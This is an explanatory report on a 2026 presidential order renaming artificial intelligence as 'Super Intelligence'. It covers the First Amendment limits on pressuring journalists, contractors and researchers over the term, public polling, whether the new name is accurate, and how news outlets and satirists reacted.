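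The doctrine does not extend to private speakers, even when the government is involved in what they do. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected federal lawyers' argument that trademarks were government speech because a federal office registers them. If a company registers "Acme Artificial Intelligence" as a trademark, the name is still the company's speech.

The government also may not force private people to use its words. In the leading case on compelled speech, the Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that public schools could not make children salute the flag. A president may insult people, and the Constitution becomes a serious obstacle only when officials act against them.

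### Retaliation and coercion

In First Amendment law, retaliation is official punishment of a person or company for protected speech. Someone who sues over it generally has to prove that the speech was protected, that an official responded in a way that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the official did so because of the speech. Saying "artificial intelligence" is plainly protected. A rude post by an official is probably not serious enough to count as retaliation, but canceling a contract would be.

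The reason for a punishment is often the hardest part to prove because officials rarely admit to punishing speech, but Trump tends to announce his motives. On September 18, 2026, he wrote on Truth Social that he was barring CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, and called their coverage false and negative. Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington blocked the ban on October 13. Kelly wrote that Trump's comments were "more than enough to show a likely causal link" between the outlets' speech and their punishment (quoted in Schroeder, 2026, *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*).

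The October 8 post could likewise be used in a lawsuit about the name, as evidence that the White House holds it against people when they use the old term. The person suing would still have to connect the post to the official who made the decision.

Officials can also punish a speaker indirectly, by pressuring a third party. The Supreme Court considered this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a suit by the National Rifle Association against Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten them with official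 power to punish or suppress the group's speech.

Courts distinguish persuasion from a threat by considering the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In his November 28 complaint about Shannon Bream, Trump named the SEC, a regulator with no power over what she says on air. A coercion claim would be much stronger if SEC staff privately told Fox's publicly traded parent company that its filings would get an easier review once the hosts stopped saying "artificial intelligence."

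To adopt an open rule about the wording of company filings, the SEC would normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and show that Congress had given it the authority. Courts let agencies require companies to disclose plain facts, but they are more skeptical when the required wording is in dispute.

A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still receive no money. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

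### The Associated Press and the Gulf of Mexico

The nearest precedent is the White House's ban on the Associated Press, which also began with a name. After Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico in January 2025, the AP kept the old name in its stylebook, which many other newsrooms follow, and acknowledged the new one. It wanted to avoid confusing its readers around the world, according to Axios' *Appeals court allows White House AP ban to continue* (2025).

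On February 11, press secretary Karoline Leavitt told the AP that it would lose access to the Oval Office and the press pool unless it revised the stylebook. The pool is a small group of journalists who accompany the president into places that can't hold the whole press corps. For more than a century, the AP had held two permanent places in it, one for a reporter and one for a photographer (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). On February 14 the White House made the exclusion indefinite.

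The AP sued three White House officials a week later. Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order but said that the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). On April 8 he granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. He ruled that if the government lets some journalists into a room, it may not keep others out because of their viewpoints. The White House could still close the Oval Office to all journalists, choose its own interviewers or exclude the AP for some other reason.

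The injunction helped the AP little in practice. The White House kept the agency out of the Oval Office again on April 14, and the next day it abolished the pool seat for wire services. McFadden found the new policy neutral on its face and refused to intervene.

On June 6, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to suspend most of Judge McFadden's injunction in *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). The ban on viewpoint discrimination applies to government property that officials have opened for private communication, which lawyers call a forum. McFadden had treated the Oval Office as a limited kind of forum whenever the pool was inside. Judge Neomi Rao held that it was not a forum even then, because the pool was there to observe the president and gather news. On this view, the president may pick pool reporters by viewpoint, just as he may give an interview to Laura Ingraham and refuse one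 to Rachel Maddow.

Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented. According to Rao, Pillard's main argument was that excluding the AP for its viewpoint was unconstitutional in any kind of space. The comparison with interviews is also not fully convincing, because an interviewer works for one outlet, while pool reporters are there partly on behalf of everyone who can't fit in the room.

On July 22, 2025, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. The court reasoned that the panel's order set no precedent and did not settle the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Associated Press v. Budowich*. Another panel heard the appeal on November 24. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had joined Rao's opinion in June, objected that if the AP won, the White House could stop calling its events pooled, News From The States reported. Law360's *Associated Press v. Taylor Budowich,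 et al* described the panel as likely to end the injunction.

The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by late 2026. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, and in September 2026 government lawyers in the CNN case were still citing the June 2025 order. They would presumably have cited a final ruling instead if they had one.

### Which doors a president can close

Access to the White House depends partly on the "hard pass", a credential that more than a thousand journalists hold. It admits them to the briefing room and press work areas, but not to the Oval Office. As the law stood in early December 2026, the location made all the difference:

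| Place or event | Can the White House exclude a journalist over viewpoint? |
|---|---|
| Briefing room and press work areas | No |
| East Room | No, under the part of the AP injunction still in force |
| Oval Office, Air Force One, Mar-a-Lago | Yes, while the appeals panel's order stands |
| Interviews with the president | Yes |

The protection for hard passes goes back to *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977), when the D.C. Circuit ruled for a reporter after the Secret Service refused him a pass without explanation. Officials must tell a journalist the grounds for a refusal, allow a reply and give a final statement of reasons. Rao's opinion accepted that officials may not deny a pass because of the content of someone's reporting.

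Kelly relied on *Sherrill* in the CNN case. Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026) explains that Kelly's order protects hard passes but not pool places, and that it binds Trump's subordinates but not Trump. The White House sent the outlets letters explaining the ban four days after announcing it. Kelly found the letters inadequate, partly because they came too late to warn anyone about the conduct the White House objected to.

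Katz (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House* that the administration appealed the next day. The Justice Department had already called *Sherrill* "wrongly decided", and if higher courts agree, a hard pass could become less secure.

### A reporter in the press pool

The White House can't lawfully take away a pool reporter's hard pass for continuing to write "AI". It can probably keep the reporter off Air Force One, even if it openly gives the word as the reason, because the appeals panel ruled against the AP in a dispute that was also over a choice of name, "Gulf of Mexico".

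The CNN dispute shows how quickly the administration can shift pressure to areas where the press is less protected. After Kelly first restored the three outlets' passes on September 24, the administration kept CNN and Politico out of the pool on trips outside Washington. The major television networks briefly stopped all pool coverage in protest, and on October 9 the Justice Department announced an antitrust investigation of them. Neither the exclusions nor the investigation had anything to do with Super Intelligence, but White House reporters had reason to consider them when deciding what to call the technology that month.

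The Pentagon followed a similar course. In March 2026 a judge struck down parts of its policy on press credentials, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *NYT v. DoD* (2026). The department wrote a new policy, and in April an appeals court let it require escorts for reporters while the dispute continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can Require Press Escorts, US Appeals Court Says* (2026). Reporters can therefore have less access than before even after their news organization wins in court.

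### A contractor writing a bid

The naming order does not govern which term a company uses in a bid for federal work, because the bid is the company's own document. Agencies must judge competing proposals by the criteria in their invitation to bid. If vocabulary isn't one of those criteria, a company whose bid is rejected for using the term "AI" has good grounds for a formal protest. It can file the protest with the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress, or with the Court of Federal Claims.

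The agency can still ask for the new name in work it pays for. If it hires a company to draft a public report in the agency's name, the report is the government's own speech, so the agency can insist on "Super Intelligence" throughout.

The First Amendment protects companies seeking their first government contract less clearly than companies that already have one. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that it protects contractors from losing existing government work because of their speech, but deliberately left open whether first-time bidders have the same protection.

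Most of the informal pressure comes from uncertainty. Evaluators use judgment when they score how well a bidder understands an agency's needs, so a bidder marked down slightly for saying "AI" would have little evidence of the motive. A protest also costs money and may annoy a customer whose business the company wants next year. Replacing "AI" with "SI" takes almost no effort, so many bidders will probably copy the agency's wording whatever they think of it, which makes a court test less likely.

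### A researcher seeking a grant

An agency that funds university research may call its program "Super Intelligence for Agriculture" and decide what research to fund under that title, but it may not use a grant to control what the researcher says elsewhere. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2013, when it ruled that the government could not require groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency couldn't require a professor, as a condition of a grant, to stop using "artificial intelligence" in lectures and papers that the grant didn't fund.

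The wording of a grant application is less protected. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed officials to consider a standard as vague as "decency" when choosing which artists to fund, though it warned against using such grants to punish disfavored viewpoints. A rejected applicant would have to show that the proposal failed because it used the term "artificial intelligence", not because of its quality. Most applications for competitive grants fail, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of that.

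Researchers also remember early 2025, when National Science Foundation staff searched grants for words associated with diversity programs. A scientist who knows about that may change a title without being asked. The new title would be less accurate, because to a specialist a "super intelligence" project on crop disease sounds very different from an "artificial intelligence" one.

Congress can also cut funding, which is harder to challenge. Trump issued an executive order against federal funding for the broadcaster NPR in 2025, and NPR sued. Separately, he asked Congress to defund the public corporation that distributed much of the money. Congress canceled the corporation's funding that July, according to the federal court opinion in *NPR v. Trump* (2026). Proving that hundreds of legislators acted to punish speech is much harder than proving that one official did. Nothing suggests that Congress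 would cut research funding over a name.

### Reported penalties

No one outside the government is known to have lost a press pass, a pool place, a contract or a grant for saying "artificial intelligence" since October 8. This is fairly good evidence that no journalist has been punished, since a reporter the White House excluded over the word would have every reason to publicize it, as the AP did. It is weaker evidence about contractors and researchers, who often don't learn the real reason for a rejection. A company that hopes to bid again may also prefer not to complain.

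## Why did the administration want a new name, and is it more accurate?

The White House justified the new name by saying that "Super Intelligence" describes the technology better than "artificial intelligence." Critics suspect the administration mainly wanted a more attractive name for something many voters dislike. Both explanations could be right, because an official can sincerely think a name is accurate and also hope it will make the technology more popular.

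### The official case

According to Stanciuc, the White House's first argument in its fact sheet on the naming order is that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The strongest systems now do more than that. In 2026, AI proved famous mathematical conjectures that no person had managed to prove, so it could not have copied those proofs from people.

Trump's own objection is to the word "artificial". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that he called the word "fake" after a White House summit on September 29 and said that it made the technology sound like a hoax. Bezos made a similar point, telling Fox News that nobody wants an artificial sweetener, according to *Trump Calls "Artificial Intelligence" Users Enemies* (Mills, 2026).

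The complaint is decades old. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, preferred the name "complex information processing". In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he admitted that "artificial" sounded pejorative, but thought "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, mentions the remark.

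In 1988 the philosopher Robert Sokolowski distinguished two meanings of "artificial". Artificial flowers are silk or paper, not real flowers, while artificial light is real light produced by a lamp. Trump hears "artificial intelligence" in the first sense, as fake intelligence. The second sense fits a program that finds a real error in real software, so the old name is accurate, but Trump is right that the word also has an unflattering meaning.

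The administration's remaining argument is about promise and national leadership, which Huston emphasized in the White House statement of October 27. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that the White House is genuinely concerned that a backlash could "stifle one of the key drivers of economic growth" and hand technological dominance to China. An official who believes this has a public-interest reason to want a hopeful name. Governments often choose such names, as Trump's first administration did when it called its Covid-19 vaccine program Operation Warp Speed. But that name applied to only one program, and people could discuss vaccines without using it.

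### An unpopular technology

Lawler attributed the change to the technology's bad reputation. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility to AI and data centers would slow development, and the new label could suggest the benefits without the old associations.

Polls gave the administration reason to worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, Americans reported using AI more while thinking less of it, and seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. By September 17, the progressive polling project Navigator Research had reported a dramatic fall in AI's favorability since December. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that a majority still used AI at least once a day. These people knew the product and had become warier of it, so a new name is less likely to impress them than people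 who had never tried it.

Quinnipiac polled adults again at the end of September and published the results the day after Trump signed the order. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. On October 8, the day of Trump's "enemy" post, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

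Trump's own ratings on AI were poor. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on September 14, 57% of respondents said he had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March, and 23% said he had handled it well. With the midterm elections approaching, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI than Republicans by 42% to 29%, and that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

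A hopeful name could build on some public goodwill toward AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances in AI but worried about jobs, and that they wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

These figures show that the administration had a motive, but they can't explain where Trump's idea came from. He first complained about the name in July 2025, months before the decline that Boudreau described, and he may just dislike the word. He also has little respect for market research. AFP quotes his book *The Art of the Deal*, in which he boasts of doing his own surveys instead of trusting "fancy" ones. AI's unpopularity is a better explanation of the timing. Trump had let the complaint drop for months, then turned it into an executive order five weeks before an election, when AI was hurting his party.

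### What Americans think of the new name

Lawler reported that in a YouGov poll taken in the week of the order, 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term for the technology and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The other 38% chose neither.

This is much better evidence of public opinion than Trump's votes on social media, because his followers are an unusual group and none of the reported ballots included the option of keeping the old name. Some of the 65% who chose "super" over "superior" may have preferred no change.

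The YouGov poll came about a week after the United Nations speech, so many respondents were comparing a phrase they had used for years with one they had barely heard. Familiarity alone would give the old name a large lead, and the gap could narrow as people hear the new name more often. Still, only nine percent favored the name the president had just promoted in that speech, while about a third of voters approved of his performance. Evidently, many of his own supporters did not favor the new name.

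Americans also don't seem to share Trump's worry that the technology sounds fake. Even under the old name, they seem to see it as a real technology with uneven abilities. In July, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with humans. On questions requiring factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. Respondents who used AI a lot rated it more highly on all three.

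### A spam filter and a frontier model

Comparing an ordinary spam filter with Claude Fable 5.2 shows how accurate the new name is. Claude Fable 5.2, which the company Anthropic released on November 9, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems available.

A spam filter and a frontier model both meet the U.S. Code's definition of AI, though the frontier model works on a larger scale. When a user gives it an objective, such as finding the fault in a program, it reads the code, applies patterns it learned in training and recommends a repair. Because the naming order uses the Code's definition, federal officials now call both systems Super Intelligence.

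The older technical term instead requires performance far above the human level in virtually all domains. The table also includes a chess program because Bostrom used one to show that excelling at a single task is not enough.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Better than the best humans at something? | Far better in virtually all domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | In speed | No |
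| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier model | Yes | Yes, including some mathematics | Not on current evidence |

The first two rows are easy to judge, and they count against Trump's claim that the new name is more accurate. Most of the software that the statute covers is closer to the spam filter than to Claude. Even if the new name fit a frontier model, the order would also apply it to thousands of systems it doesn't fit.

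People reasonably disagree about the third row. Mills cites a 2023 ranking in which researchers at Google DeepMind placed ChatGPT on the first level of their scale, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. That ranking is very little evidence about the models of late 2026. The scale is more useful than the ranking because it measures breadth separately from performance. The researchers accepted that some narrow programs, such as the chess engine Stockfish, were already superhuman, and kept the name "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of tasks.

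### The best evidence for "super"

The strongest case for the new name comes from mathematics. On September 8, two weeks before Trump's speech, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November came a proof, produced with AI's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

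Expert mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, and "super" is a fair adjective for a system that can help to settle them.

The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six models met its standard for employees on any task drawn from the group's own work.

That is one employer's work, and a model that falls short there may still do better than most people would. But superintelligence requires much more than doing a job competently. A system that greatly exceeded humans in nearly every field would do at least as well as a good employee on some assignments. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but ordinary research work is too large a field to be one of them.

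Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the failures. Nobody has a similar automatic check for whether a report has emphasized the right finding. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Mills cites, describes general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that it excels at some things and fails at others. That word fits the evidence better than "artificial" or "super".

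The White House is therefore right that some systems far exceed what McCarthy's generation could build, but that doesn't make the old name inaccurate. "Artificial intelligence" means intelligence made by people, however clever it may be. Scientific names also stay in use after the expectations behind them prove wrong. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, and physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms.

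### Objections and replies

Mills reports that Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who studies the politics of AI, objects to the new name because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a threshold that no current system has reached.

The overlap matters most in debates about safety, where people often want one rule for existing systems and another for a system that could outthink its makers. Suppose an adviser recommends that nobody build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. A reader used to the government's vocabulary could reasonably reply that the country has used Super Intelligence for years, for tasks such as sorting email. Lawmakers who have proposed banning superintelligence face the same ambiguity. The capital letters and the space help distinguish the terms in writing, but the two sound identical when spoken in a hearing.

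Defenders of the name can answer that the order defines exactly which systems it means, and that researchers still have other terms for the stronger idea, such as "artificial superintelligence". That answer works for someone who reads the order's definitions carefully, but it helps much less in speeches, headlines and conversations between legislators and constituents, where most people meet the term.

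The new name could help the people who warn about AI, though Trump presumably didn't intend that. If the government calls the technology Super Intelligence, fears of a superhuman machine become harder to dismiss as science fiction. Trump came close to acknowledging this problem on December 4, when he conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Barack Obama, objects that the new name exaggerates. In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) argues that the language people already use puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". On this view, Trump dropped the more useful half of the old name. "Artificial" reminds people that a company built the system and made choices about how it behaves, whereas "Super Intelligence" does not indicate that it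 is a machine.

Part of Litt's objection has weakened as the models have improved. It is hard to argue that "intelligence" exaggerates the abilities of a system that can settle a century-old conjecture. The word was a much greater exaggeration in 1956, when the field adopted it for programs that could barely do anything, and people got used to it. Litt's point about artifice still holds, because we can't infer from a system's abilities who made it or who is responsible for it.

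Dubé told AFP that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome", and he called it "a poor choice of new brand". He also thought it "wishful thinking" to expect a name that mischaracterizes the technology to change public sentiment.

That is an informed guess, and the polls on AI don't settle it. YouGov asked people which name they thought was better, not which one alarmed them more. A proper test would describe the same product to two randomly chosen groups, using a different name for each, and compare how worried they were. The result is not obvious, because "super" also has cheerful associations, as in "superhero."

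Dubé has a stronger case that no name could fix the problem. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%), and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A name that those leaders promote is unlikely to make people trust them. Opponents of data centers told UMass Poll that their concerns included natural resources, land use and utility bills. Huang has started calling data centers "super intelligence factories", but the new name doesn't change electricity bills.

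In late November, two months into the campaign, the CNN analyst Harry Enten cited polling that put Trump's approval on AI at 30%, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). The UMass poll had put it at 23%, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the difference isn't evidence of a gain. The 30% figure does suggest that the new name had not transformed opinion.

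### Do official renamings change common speech?

Name changes sometimes work, mostly when the people making them also control how others first encounter the thing. In the 1980s doctors shortened "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" to "magnetic resonance imaging", partly because patients associated "nuclear" with radiation. The change was meant to calm the public, as Trump's critics think his is, and it succeeded completely. But few patients had learned the old name, and they heard the new one from the person operating the scanner.

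Names the public already uses are harder to replace. New York City renamed Sixth Avenue "Avenue of the Americas" in 1945, and New Yorkers still call it Sixth Avenue. Congress renamed the food stamp program in 2008, when recipients were already using plastic cards instead of stamps. Many people still say "food stamps", even though the official name is plainly more accurate.

The closest presidential precedent may be Lyndon Johnson's renaming of Cape Canaveral as Cape Kennedy, which he announced in November 1963, days after John F. Kennedy's assassination. Many Floridians disliked the change, despite its far more sympathetic motive, and the state restored the centuries-old name in 1973. The government had more success with its own NASA launch site, which Johnson named the Kennedy Space Center at the same time and which kept that name.

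Linehan (2026), in *Donald Trump’s rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, argues from such failures that rebranding campaigns always come second to how people choose to speak. The scanners are an exception, but renaming AI is much more like renaming Sixth Avenue than renaming a new medical machine. Hundreds of millions of people already knew the term before Trump proposed a new one, and most of them encounter the technology through a company's product, not a federal document.

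The abbreviation is another obstacle. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that the old name took off once it became "AI". "SI" is just as short, but scientists already use it for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. NIST, the agency responsible for measurement standards in the United States, now has to use "SI" for both.

Early figures support Linehan. Enten found that over the previous month "artificial intelligence" had led "super intelligence" in Google searches in all 50 states. Searches are a rough measure because many people who use the technology type only "AI" or a product's name, and some who searched for "super intelligence" were probably reading about Trump. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a name that had entered ordinary speech would probably have led in at least one state.

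## Which name did news organisations use?

No major news organization seems to have adopted "Super Intelligence" as its usual term for the technology, and the outlets that Trump criticized by name kept using "artificial intelligence". The new name was probably not going to enter ordinary speech unless newspapers and broadcasters used it.

### The first two days

Trump's post of October 8 was one sentence with no explanation, so the articles about it differed mainly in what each reporter added.

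The Axios headline that afternoon was 'Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!" The White House uses it'. Besides AI.gov, Scribner found "artificial intelligence" on the website of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the office of Michael Kratsios, the adviser whose job was to propose a legal definition of the new name. Scribner also warned that the new name blurs the difference between AI and superintelligence.

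De La Garza's short article for Raw Story focused on the insult. Its headline referred to a new "enemy" of the White House and called the one-sentence post a "scathing social media rant". The article did not mention the naming order, which applied only to federal agencies.

That was the main point of Stanciuc's article the following morning in The Next Web, a European technology site. Its summary said that the order "binds only agencies" and that courts limit how far officials can press newspapers and companies. This was the most useful of the early reports for anyone who wondered whether the post could get them into trouble. *Trump declares anyone saying AI is 'the enemy'* (2026), published by the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup, just restated the post in its headline and summary.

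One early objection came from the far right, in Kyrylenko's (2026) *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*. It ran in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has long been suspicious of federal power. The article's summary acknowledged that Trump sees AI as an economic and national security imperative, but added that "technological ambitions do not supersede constitutional rights." The headline also linked the post to a wider campaign against critics of the technology, which none of the other four headlines did. The article appeared seven weeks before Brit Hume and other well-known conservatives raised the First Amendment. The New American is a small magazine, though, and a poor guide to how the conservative press as a whole received the post.

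None of these five headlines contained "Super Intelligence", the name Trump wrote the post to promote. Four contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and the fifth, Raw Story's, contained neither name.

By late October, outlets with opposite politics were framing the campaign in much the same way. On October 27, after Trump promised to ban the old term, The Daily Beast, which is usually hostile to him, published *Trump Declares War on Two Words in Bizarre Spat With Murdoch Paper* (Rosciglione, 2026). The conservative site Townhall followed the next morning with *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (Charles, 2026). The Daily Beast was ruder and called "artificial intelligence" the technology's "actual name". Townhall's summary, like Newsweek's report, treated the promised ban as already in force.

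### Few announced a policy

Large newsrooms set their rules on wording and spelling in a stylebook. The Associated Press, which publishes the most influential one in the United States, does not appear to have ruled on "Super Intelligence". News reports about the dispute don't mention a ruling from Reuters, The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal.

By September 27, five days after Trump's United Nations speech, the AP stylebook's staff had posted a reminder that writers should not describe AI systems as if they were human, because the systems can't think. In *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, an article in the technology magazine Futurism, Landymore (2026) reported that some enthusiasts were furious. The reminder did not address what to call the technology, but editors who want reporters to avoid overstating what these systems can do are unlikely to welcome a name that implies greater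 abilities.

A newsroom that keeps "artificial intelligence" may say nothing about it because its reporters can go on writing what they wrote before. The AP, by contrast, had to tell its members what to call the Gulf of Mexico, which other countries also border. Editors may also prefer not to publish a stylebook entry because the White House punished the AP over one in 2025. This second reason is a guess, as no editor seems to have given it in public.

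### What reporters wrote

Without announced policies, the best evidence is what the outlets printed. The table gives one example from each.

| Outlet | Date | Usual word | How it wrote the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | September 23 | AI | "super intelligence", lowercase, in quotation marks |
| Fox Business | September 29 | AI | "Super Intelligence", in quotation marks; "SI accord", without them |
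| Reuters | October 7 | AI | "super intelligence", in quotation marks |
| Axios | October 8 | AI | "super intelligence", in quotation marks |
| Townhall | December 1 | AI | "super intelligence", in quotation marks |
| Newsweek | December 6 | AI | "superintelligence", one word, mostly without quotation marks |

The Reuters example is a headline about the Justice Department's instructions to its lawyers, as the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran it. Stanciuc cites the story. One article is weak evidence of a whole organisation's usage, but all six used "AI" as the ordinary word and attributed the new name to Trump.

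Reporters usually use quotation marks to repeat an official's word without adopting it. The AP was especially careful in its September 23 story about the State Department email. It called the speech an "attempt to rebrand the technology" and put quotation marks even around "officially", Trump's word for how he was changing the name. It also wrote "super intelligence" in lowercase, although the government capitalizes both words.

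Fox Business came closest to using the new name as its own. Compton's headline describes Trump as "rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'" while technology executives sign a "separate SI accord". The headline doesn't put "SI" in quotation marks, perhaps because the writer thought it was part of the accord's title or because it was short enough to fit. The page still had the tag "Artificial Intelligence", and the site's technology menu had a section called "AI".

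Newsweek's usage is the most confusing. In an article about how the name was confusing federal agencies, Giella wrote that Trump had told them to replace AI with "SI or superintelligence", the one-word spelling of the older technical term. The article then defined that older term, under the heading "What Is Superintelligence?", and reported a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. A reader could easily conclude that Trump had ordered agencies to talk about a machine that nobody has built yet. Baobao Zhang had objected to this overlap between the new name and the older term.

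### The Wall Street Journal

The Journal does not seem to have changed its usage after Trump singled it out on October 27. The best evidence is that on November 28, Trump (2026) was still complaining that the paper never used his term. "Never" is probably an exaggeration, since it is hard to report on the renaming without printing the new name. But he had publicly asked the paper when it would switch, and he would surely have boasted if it had.

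It is less clear whether the Journal ever answered him. Rosciglione's article on the day of the complaint included no response from the paper, and Trump did not mention one in November.

There is no sign that Rupert Murdoch's family, which controls the parent companies of both the Journal and Fox News, told the two newsrooms to hold out. Their choice can be explained without such an instruction, because the AP and Reuters made the same choice and Murdoch owns neither.

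### Fox News

Fox News is a better test of whether Trump could influence the press than the Journal is, because many of its hosts and viewers like him. Shannon Bream, the host he complained about on November 28, anchors the network's Sunday political program. The weekend before, according to Ornedo, the program had run a segment on AI, and Bream had interviewed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about a string of technology outages. Clayton holds one of the four offices that Trump put in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

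Mollman reported that Bream kept using the term "AI" in a broadcast on the subject the day after Trump's complaint. She referred to the dispute once, while interviewing Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. "Whether you want to call it AI, super intelligence, whatever it is," she said, the questions remained the same. She politely declined to adopt the president's name, treating it as one option among several.

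Hume's rebuke got the most attention, but Charles Gasparino of Fox Business went further. He wrote that he couldn't wait to violate the "law" on First Amendment grounds, then added that there would be no such law. Latchem (2026) reported in *Fox Colleagues Rally Behind Anchor Who Snubbed Trump on Air* that Jessica Tarlov and Leslie Marshall also cheered Bream on. Their support is less surprising, since both are liberals whose job at Fox is largely to disagree with the conservatives.

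Some headlines made this sound like a decision by the network. The Daily Beast ran *Fox News Turns On Trump After ‘Idiotic’ Online Rant* (Francis, 2026), but the people Francis quoted from Fox, Hume and Gasparino, were posting on their own X accounts. Gasparino had applied the word "idiotic" to a possible disclosure rule for companies, not to Trump's post. On December 1, Townhall published *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026), whose headline also said that Fox hosts "vow to defy him". The nearest thing to a vow in the other accounts is a half-joking promise by Gasparino, who is a correspondent, not a host. Fox News did not immediately respond when Ornedo asked for comment, and it does not appear to have announced a policy since.

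People on the right may have criticized Trump so openly in late November partly because his party had lost both houses of Congress that month. Francis's article suggested that conservatives had become less indulgent of him after the defeat. It also quoted the Republican influencer Kelly McCarty, who complained of "more speech policing". The defeat doesn't explain news organisations' choice of words, because Fox Business was already writing "AI" on the day Trump signed the order, five weeks before the election.

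### Newsmax and Townhall

Newsmax competes with Fox for conservative viewers, so it was a likely candidate to switch names if any broadcaster wanted to please Trump. MIT Technology Review found on November 2 that it had not switched, according to Newsroom America's summary. The summary is a second-hand account that gives this only one line, and Newsmax may have switched later. The finding fits with what other conservative outlets did. For example, Townhall's site menu still advertised a product called "Patriot AI" on the page where it reported Trump's demand for a mandate.

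Conservative editors also had little reason to think that the old word would always offend the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had far more reason than any journalist to follow Trump's order, but according to the same summary, he said "AI" in an interview on October 3, four days after Trump signed it.

This makes it hard to infer a political motive from a newsroom's choice of name. Conservative and liberal outlets both used "AI", and an outlet might do so to defy Trump or just as easily because its audience knows the word. A switch to "SI" would have been much stronger evidence of a political motive.

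### Satire

At least one publication existed only to make jokes about the campaign. The Super Intelligencer (2026), an online satirical newspaper, called itself "America's Most Accurately Named Newspaper" and had reached its sixth issue by November 9. Its price was one token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for.

The lead story in that issue has Trump interrupting a podcast host to correct "AI" to "SI". Unnamed analysts praise the method for achieving compliance in every documented case, "of which there is one", and officials estimate that at that rate the president will have to speak to every adult in the country individually. The paper mixes real news with invented experts, so the story is not evidence that the conversation took place. But the joke is based on a real weakness in the campaign, because Trump had no practical way to make people outside the government use his word.

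Most of the mockery on social media was cruder. Raw Story's *Trump derided as 'delusional' after bonkers threat stupefies onlookers* (2026) collected reactions to the complaint about Bream, including "What a loser" from Landon Hall, a former journalist and editor. The selection was small, like the site's earlier collection of replies from Trump's supporters.

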